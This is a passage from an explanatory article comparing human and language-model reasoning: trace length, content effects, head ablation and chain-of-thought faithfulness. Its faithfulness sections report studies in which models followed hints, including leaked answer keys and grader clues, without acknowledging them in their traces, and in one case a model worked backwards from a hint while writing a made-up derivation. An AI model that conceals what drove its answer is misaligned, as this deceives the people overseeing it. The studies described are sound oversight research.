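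The researchers compared how long people took with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used, testing two versions of the instructions in each experiment. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini, and eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. With 50 items per experiment, a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected nearly half the time, so the study cannot rule out a modest match, though R1 showed no sign of one. The task requires little written reasoning, and a model receives an invented word as a few arbitrary tokens, which may hide the parts of the word that guide a human reader.

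Another test asks whether trace lengths behave sensibly on their own terms. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, proposed that an efficient model should write more for problems that need more steps, and that two unrelated problems asked together should take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. If $C(x)$ is the average trace length for problem $x$, then

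$$C(x_1\text{ and }x_2)\approx C(x_1)+C(x_2)$$

The 11 models tested largely met the first condition. Their traces got steadily longer as the number of times a problem required the same operation rose from one to 30. On 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, however, the length of the trace for both problems together differed from the sum of the separate lengths by an average of 32% to 53% of that sum. If two problems take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens separately, a typical trace for both might be 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than the expected 3,000. Some of this difference is chance, because each length is an average of only eight attempts.

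In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,197 tokens for a squaring problem but 817 for one that required a sum and then the same squaring. It was also right less often on the simpler problem (38% against 50%). Some of the extra length seems to be waste. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on correct traces in which the length for a combined problem was close to the sum of the lengths for its parts. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training on correct traces chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues did not test people, whose times may not add up neatly either, since people tire and lose their place.

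### When the subject matter changes the answer

Two solvers can spend similar effort on a problem and still make different mistakes. Psychologists have long known that people's mistakes in logic depend on what the problem is about, which they call a content effect. The usual demonstration is a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A alone or A and 4. They do much better on a version with the same logic, where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and they choose whom to check among a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old.

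*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that realistic rules also helped several language models, including GPT-3.5. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still make some of the same mistakes as people. In Arthur's story questions, people were right 82.5% of the time on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the items R1 missed may be ambiguous.

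Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, made the most detailed comparison of everyday mistakes. They gave 142 people and 46 models questions about simple causes and effects, each with two possible answers. The table shows how people did on four of the 11 kinds of question.

| What the question tests | Example | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An action that changes an object | The cup is empty. Ali pours water in it. Is it wet or dry? | 92% |
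| An action that leaves an object unchanged | The empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79% |
| The direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Is Chicago north or south of Ali? | 64% |
| The direction of a nearby object | The box is east of Ali. Ali turns around. Is the box east or west of Ali? | 58% |

People averaged 71%. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, averaged 61%, but its results resembled people's more closely than any other model's. Across question types, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but both resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Part of this difference may come from the method. For open models such as Gemma, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred one answer,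 while for R1 and GPT-5.2 they recorded only whether the answer was right, which provides less information for calculating a correlation.

### The soup and the stove

People can answer a question wrongly even when they know the relevant fact. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, the expected answer is that it gets colder, but both often say warmer. Yet when people are told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, and are asked where the soup was, most correctly choose the table. The mistake of saying warmer resembles the one in the car wash question.

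The item is an imperfect test because soup on a table cools only if it starts out warmer than the room, and the question doesn't say that it does. Readers also expect remarks to be relevant, so they may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup. But changing only the food had a large effect. With coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, and with stew, fewer than 1% did. Perhaps readers can easily picture stew going onto a stove, whereas coffee usually comes out of a machine.

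Most of these mistakes were not careless. When people in a second group got a question wrong and saw it again later in the test, they tended to repeat their answer, and some wrote justifications for it.

### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers can switch off parts of an open model to see which ones cause a mistake, which they can't do with a person's reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan asked whether each attention head in a model responded more to the structure of a problem or to its subject matter. Attention heads, which they often call neurons, are the separate units that carry out attention within each layer.

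Researchers took a question, such as one where a painting is north of Ali, and wrote two kinds of variation. Changing "north" to "south" alters the right answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" does not. They ran the model on each variation, copied the output of one attention head, and inserted it into the same head as the model processed the original question. If the copy from the "mountain" version shifted the model's answer more, they classed the head as sensitive to content. If the copy from the "south" version shifted it more, they classed the head as sensitive to abstract structure.

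Removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads, by setting their output to zero, made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Removing structure-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The same pattern held on average across 15 models.

This is evidence that these models resemble people because they respond to subject matter. But removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. Content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage can affect every later layer, and the randomly chosen heads were not matched to them by layer. The researchers also told the models to reply with only the answer, so the experiment explains the immediate answers of open models, not what happens in a long trace or inside GPT-5.2.

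### Patterns or models of the world

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning, in people and in language models, relies heavily on pattern matching. On this view, when a person reads about stew and a stove, the whole scene reminds them of similar scenes, and they answer from those instead of working out where the heat goes. This method depends on details that shouldn't matter, but it suits everyday life, where changing an object often does change the outcome.

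The rival view is that people use structured models of the world, which represent causes and relations separately from the particular things involved. Someone with such a model of compass directions should know that turning around never changes what is north of them, whether it is a painting or a city. Supporters can explain the mistakes by saying that a person may have the right model but lack the time, attention or memory to apply it, or may misread the question and then reason correctly about the wrong scene.

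Repeated mistakes are evidence against momentary lapses, but not against misreading, since someone who misreads a question once may well do so again. The resemblance to language models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models learn mostly from text that people wrote. A model could pick up the association between stew and stoves from that text without sharing the process that produces the mistake in people. On the other hand, even if people have structured mental models, that doesn't by itself predict such different results for coffee and stew.

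The two views are compatible, and Studdiford and Lupyan treat them that way. They found heads that responded to abstract structure, and they accept that people can step back and recognise their mistakes. The remaining dispute is over how much of ordinary reasoning uses such structure. A useful test would be to give people more time and a reason to be careful. If they then treated coffee and stew alike, that would favour the view that people apply structured models imperfectly, and if the difference persisted, it would favour the view that they rely on patterns.

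### Equal scores from opposite strengths

People and models can also reach the same score while struggling with different parts of a task. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, sees red or green, and finally names the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A then shows red, its chance rises to

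$$\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.5}=0.375$$

A second red would raise it to 52%, while a green on the first press would have lowered it to about 6%. The best strategy, which wins 67.8% of games, is to always press the most probable button available and name the most probable one at the end. People and the best model each won about 61%.

People lost only 1.5 percentage points to poor choices of presses, but another 5.8 to drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. Models reasoning at length lost more to poor presses (5.1 points) than to wrong conclusions (2.9). More reasoning mainly improved the conclusions, yet GPT-OSS-20B spent more tokens on choosing its presses than on its final answer. A long trace from a model like this therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the extra reasoning helped.

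In *Reason to Play* (2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared how people and models learn new games. Thirty-two people played simple video games in a brain scanner, with coloured squares for objects and no explanation of the rules. Eight reasoning models received the same information as text, along with general hints about such games. Most of the models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, but the best model solved only 65% of the levels, while people solved 75%.

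The difference came after the first win, when people needed a median of 32 moves to win the same level again and the models needed 45 to 88. Smaller models often replayed their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one appeared in their traces. The DeepSeek models hardly ever did this, so it may be a weakness of small models rather than of reasoning models in general.

The researchers also showed the models what each person had seen and used the models' activations to predict that person's brain activity. The predictions were far better than those from networks trained only on the games, but even the highest correlations, in visual areas, were only about 0.07 to 0.10. Such low values are common because brain scans are noisy. The researchers recorded the activations before the models wrote anything, and removing 90% of the earlier play from the input made little difference. The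 match between activations and brain activity therefore reflects how a model represents the current state of the game, and Botos and colleagues do not take it as evidence that models and people plan alike.

### Experience and when to stop

People and language models both bring a lot of knowledge to a new game, which helps explain why they learn it so much faster than a network that starts from nothing. But they acquired that knowledge very differently. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words in 20 years, whereas a large model learns from trillions of tokens. Reasoning models then practice on problems with checkable answers, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at them. People get far less text and far less of this practice, but they also handle objects, move around and live with the results of their mistakes. The cost-of-thinking study leaves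 open how models cope with problems that need knowledge no text spells out, according to MIT News.

People and models also have different reasons to stop thinking. Thinking takes people time and effort, and the economist Herbert Simon argued that they therefore stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Arthur's participants, who were told to be quick but accurate, took about nine minutes over 40 questions. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on length, so a longer trace did not reduce the reward until it reached the maximum length.

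Even so, models seem to learn to save some effort. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models which two of several variables determined an outcome. With three variables there are three possible pairs, and models usually tested them one by one. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs, and models more often went through the observations and eliminated every pair that did not fit. They switched less often when each observation could rule out few pairs. The researchers see this as a sensible use of limited resources that emerged without being rewarded. The study did not include human participants, and the strategies were classified by a language model that agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

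Models can also fail to stop. When Arthur had the software always pick the most probable next token, models got stuck repeating nearly identical text on some questions. Arthur kept those traces in the analysis but excluded people who took disproportionately long, assuming they had left the computer.

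## Does the written reasoning report what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace comes before the answer but did not necessarily produce it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer. Traces often leave out things that influenced the answer, and some answers would have been the same without the trace. How often either happens varies greatly between models and tasks.

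Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into several requirements, and they do not expect a trace to put every internal computation into words. Most experiments test one of these properties:

- Completeness: the trace mentions everything that strongly influenced the answer.
- Dependence: the answer depends on the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer.
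- Sufficiency: a reader can get from the trace to the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the hypotenuse is $\sqrt{25+144}=13$ and that the perimeter is therefore 30. A reader can follow these steps to the answer, so the trace is sufficient. But this triangle is a textbook example, and if the model still answers 30 without the trace, the answer did not depend on it. Barez and colleagues describe a different failure, in which a model calculates the hypotenuse as 16 and later uses 13 without comment. A reader who followed the written calculation would get 33, while the model answers 30. If the question included a note wrongly giving the perimeter as 32, the model might copy that total into its last step without mentioning the note, which would make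 the trace incomplete.

Developers read traces to check on their models, so these findings matter for oversight.

### The hint test

The usual test of completeness gives the model a hint and then looks for it in the trace:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
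4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces for those answers acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%. Unchanged answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position for a new question even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

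*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, May 2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, using questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. There were six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a clue to what the grading program expected, and an answer obtained without authorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

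Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. One kind, rearranging the options, changed few answers. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship to model size.

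| Hint | Answers that switched | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 54% | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 26% | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |

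Young suggests that training encourages models to discuss ethical violations, which would explain why their reasoning traces acknowledged a stolen answer more often than a professor's opinion. This explanation fits an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which, according to Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

The hint may not have caused some of the unacknowledged switches. Young turned off the random choice of tokens, but any added text can still change an answer when two options are nearly tied. If irrelevant text changed 6% of answers, spread evenly over the three other options, 2% of all answers would switch to the hinted option. That would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key, but it would account for nearly a fifth of the switches to a supposed earlier answer.

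The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach the answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. So nearly all the traces with the professor hint mentioned the professor, but many did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

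Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first between the two methods, and Olmo 3.1 Think from third to ninth, although Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable. Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in an earlier study, and Young thinks that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may all have contributed.

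Someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned it but only 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the figures aren't enough to establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a trace.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

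Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish an incomplete account from a false one. A transformer's computation is spread across many layers and positions, so any summary in words must leave something out. People also leave influences out of their explanations. A trace could fail to mention the professor and still contain the reasoning that led to the answer.

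To test whether answers depended on the written reasoning, researchers replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. A changed answer meant that it had depended on the trace. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models they tested. They also made small models unlearn individual reasoning steps. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

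Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the trace the model writes after reading the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad\text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

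The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the trace it produced is kept. Suppose the probability is 5% without the hint or the altered trace, 20% with only the hint, and 45% with only the altered trace. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three of their small models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the hint. For hints in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

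This shows that many of the traces affected the answers. But a trace can affect an answer while hiding why its arguments favour that answer. In the same way, a consultant whose client has told them which bid to favour can write a report that persuades a colleague who never heard the instruction. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and used this to reach 4. A reader would assume that the model had calculated the 0.8, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get that value.

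Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% at $k=16$ for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as evidence that single traces are often just incomplete. However, this measure cannot fall as $k$ increases, whatever the reason traces omit the hint. If only 12% of traces mention a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1-0.88^{16}\approx 87\%$. Someone checking a model also usually has only one trace to read.

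They reply that the curves stayed nearly flat for other hints, which they would not expect if models mentioned hints at random. But a hint that almost no trace mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve. The measurements are also unreliable, because only 36% of the traces that their automated judge marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it. The results still held when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint.

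The objection is therefore right that a trace can leave out a hint and still affect the answer. But such a trace is incomplete. If it never mentions the professor, a reader can't tell from it whether the professor's opinion changed the answer. That information may be available elsewhere. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) cites a study in which probes of a model's activations predicted its use of a hint before it had written anything.

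### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the trace without using a hint, by altering the trace and asking for the answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an ordinary language model with 175 billion weights, told to think step by step. Its traces averaged four sentences.

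In one test, researchers cut each reasoning trace short after every sentence and made the model answer from what was left. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of those answers were effectively settled before the model wrote any reasoning.

Next they inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%, so its answer depended on the trace.

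A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will give its original answer, and the test will wrongly count the model as having ignored the trace. This is a bigger problem for today's reasoning models, whose training has made self-correction common, than it was for the model Lanham and colleagues tested.

They also had a language model reword another copy of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the original wording. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model did no better than when it answered immediately, so the extra passes through the network alone did not help this model.

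How much the answers depended on the trace did not closely match how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Larger models usually depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could more often answer without help. Later work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task. A trace may therefore be a better guide to how a model solved a hard algebra problem than to how it answered an easy everyday question.

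### What rewards for right answers do to traces

Verifiable rewards usually score only the final answer, so training with them might make answers depend more on traces, or less. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked dependence and sufficiency in small Qwen and Llama models during this training.

They measure dependence with a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer if it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens. Then

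$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the model gives that answer. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are equal, to 1. CIR is about 0.27 if the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, and zero if the probability is 0.9 from the first token.

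A trace can be necessary even when its CIR score is low. If the same jump comes after the first tenth of the trace and the model spends the rest checking its answer, CIR is about 0.05, even though the first tenth determined the answer.

The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses a second language model as the reader. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, then ask the reader for an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Withholding the question prevents the reader from solving the problem on its own, but it also penalises a clear trace that doesn't restate the question's details. However, a trace can pass without containing every step.

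The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved overall, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the traces began to include slopes, equations and a calculated intersection. On puzzles about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the traces shrank to a vague plan, even though the model got more answers right.

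Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need to reason in words on some of these puzzles, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where both CIR and SR had ended up below 0.15, this copy scored about five points higher on average than the model that wrote traces. On the other puzzles, the model that wrote traces was 18 points ahead. These results support their explanation of the low scores, and make it less likely that the model was finding the answer early in the trace and then checking it.

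The results changed when the researchers trained the model to imitate traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. They did this for eight puzzles with scores near zero, and left the final answers out of the traces.

| Prior training | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 traces | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 traces | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
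| 512 traces | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without the examples and between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of them. DeepSeek similarly started R1's training with a few thousand readable traces, so the low scores may apply more to models trained like R1-Zero than to R1 and its successors.

Yu and colleagues' other remedy needs no examples. It adds either CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight. Each addition generally improved both scores and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, the researchers also calculated SR with any restatement of the question removed, and it still improved. The extra reward did not reliably help on puzzles that the model could hardly solve to begin with. The models were also small, and nobody has shown that the remedy works as well on the long traces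 of leading models.

### Dots and borrowed traces

Some networks can benefit from tokens that mean nothing to a reader. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write rows of dots instead of reasoning steps. The dots let the transformers solve artificial problems that they could not solve when answering immediately, such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute in parallel. But because the dots are always the same, they cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first the way an ordinary trace can. The networks also needed specially designed training data to learn to use the dots, which may be why dots did not help Lanham and colleagues' model.

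In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained networks on traces that belonged to other problems. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The correct traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check them. For the swapped version, the researchers kept each maze and its solution but replaced the correct trace with one from a different maze.

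Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same thing with artificial school mathematics. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, and the question is how many organs a marsh contains. Each result is the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 is 16, and the final answer, 21 × 16, is 14.

| Accuracy on new problems | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
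|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes of the kind used in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Mathematics, 20 operations (harder than in training) | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones and far more than no trace, but in mathematics they were worse than no trace. A network trained on swapped traces could handle short problems without help, but on long ones it did little better than always answering zero, which scores about 15%. The maze result therefore does not show that the content of traces is unimportant in general.

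Scrambled traces had a different effect. Puduppully and colleagues put the tokens from the first 30% of the sentences in random order and left the rest intact. On problems with 15 operations, a network trained on these traces scored 75%, about 50 points more than without a trace, although none of its traces passed the checker. The traces still contained the right names and numbers, and the network could apparently use them in an order no person could follow.

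Even networks trained only on correct traces sometimes reached right answers by invalid steps. On the hardest mathematics problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these traces had no visible error in format or arithmetic, so finding the fault required comparing the trace with the problem. In the manatee problem, for example, a trace might use the number of manatees where it should use the number of salivary glands. Both are 21, so the answer would still be right.

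Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more valid. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze networks, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another, that share stayed at about 97% or 98%. As in R1-Zero's training, the reward did not depend on whether the trace was valid.

These networks had fewer than 400 million weights and were trained only on mazes or artificial arithmetic. A large language model has already learned from ordinary text how statements usually follow from one another, which could make its traces more meaningful. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they did not test whether the traces reflected the computation behind the answers. There is some evidence from models that already knew language.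 *Position* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen models trained further on incorrect traces with correct answers did better at answering questions than models trained on correct traces.

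## When does a model settle on its answer?

A model may settle on its answer near the start of a trace and still write thousands more tokens. To find out when it settles, researchers compare three things at successive points in the trace: what the text so far shows about the answer, what the model would answer if it had to stop there, and what answer a separate program can predict from the model's activations.

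### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at a chosen point and note which answer the model eventually gave. For a yes-or-no question, a simple probe multiplies each number in the list of activations $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

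$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the recorded answers. Researchers then test the probe on new questions and often report its success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a test includes questions about wars, and the answer to most of them is "no". A probe that detects whether a question is about a war will predict the model's answers quite well, even if the model has not worked anything out yet. One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that is given only the words of the question. Another is to change the activations and check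 whether the answer changes.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a signal that failed the second test. From the first step of a trace, their probe predicted whether the trace would go wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, but four ways of intervening on this signal all failed to correct the errors. When the researchers copied activations from correct traces into wrong ones, the output became incoherent. The model may still use the signal in some way, since an intervention can fail because it is too crude, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the probe's success alone would have suggested.

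### How forced answering works

Forced answering, unlike a probe, needs no training. Researchers cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did, then record the probability of each possible answer. This measures how likely the model is to give each answer at that point, whereas a probe may pick up information that has no influence on the output.

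However, cutting the reasoning short only shows what the model would answer if it had to stop. A student interrupted halfway through an exam question will usually write an answer too, even if they haven't finished thinking. The interruption also puts the model in an unusual situation, which small models seem to handle badly.

### *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied both methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also gave each unfinished trace to a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which answer the original model was heading for. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to abstain if the text gave no clear sign.

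The questions had four options each and came from two sets. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and its questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions, which usually take several steps of scientific reasoning.

A simple probe that used the activations from one position in the trace predicted R1's MMLU answers only 32% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations from all positions so far and learns which to weight most. It averaged 88% accuracy over all points in the trace.

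On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the outside reader could tell which answer the model would give. On GPQA-Diamond, they started much less accurate and improved gradually, at a rate closer to the reader's. To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each twentieth of the trace, then averaged the gap between the reader's rate and each other method's rate.

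| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the length of the whole trace is set to 1, 0.417 means roughly that the reader's accuracy rose 42 percentage points more than the probe's from start to end. The probe's accuracy rose less because it could already predict most answers at the start. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the two accuracies rose at almost the same rate, so new text added information for both the reader and the probe. GPT-OSS-120B falls between these two cases on the hard questions.

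The measure misses a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. The gap on MMLU is also larger because the outside reader is instructed to abstain while a trace is still going through the options neutrally, whereas the probe can make its best guess. Someone reading the same text without that instruction might often guess right too.

The researchers also tested smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces. On MMLU, the probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the model with 1.5 billion weights to 73% for the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. This is probably because larger models can answer more questions without working through them. But R1 also differs in its base model and training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

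### Backtracking and stopping early

Phrases such as "wait" and "I see now" would be misleading if a model were sure of its answer throughout. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each paragraph in which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These traces contained 2.0 of the marked events per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

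The rates of such turns differ by a factor of about two, which supports the claim that a model is more likely to write "wait" when its activations do not already point firmly to one answer. That difference does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The timing is also unclear. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten paragraphs after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS-120B differed from both.

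A probe can also save computation by stopping the trace once its confidence is high enough. On MMLU, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. If a model that is right 90% of the time kept 97% of its accuracy, it would be right about 87.3% of the time and make over a quarter more mistakes.

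### The commitment boundary

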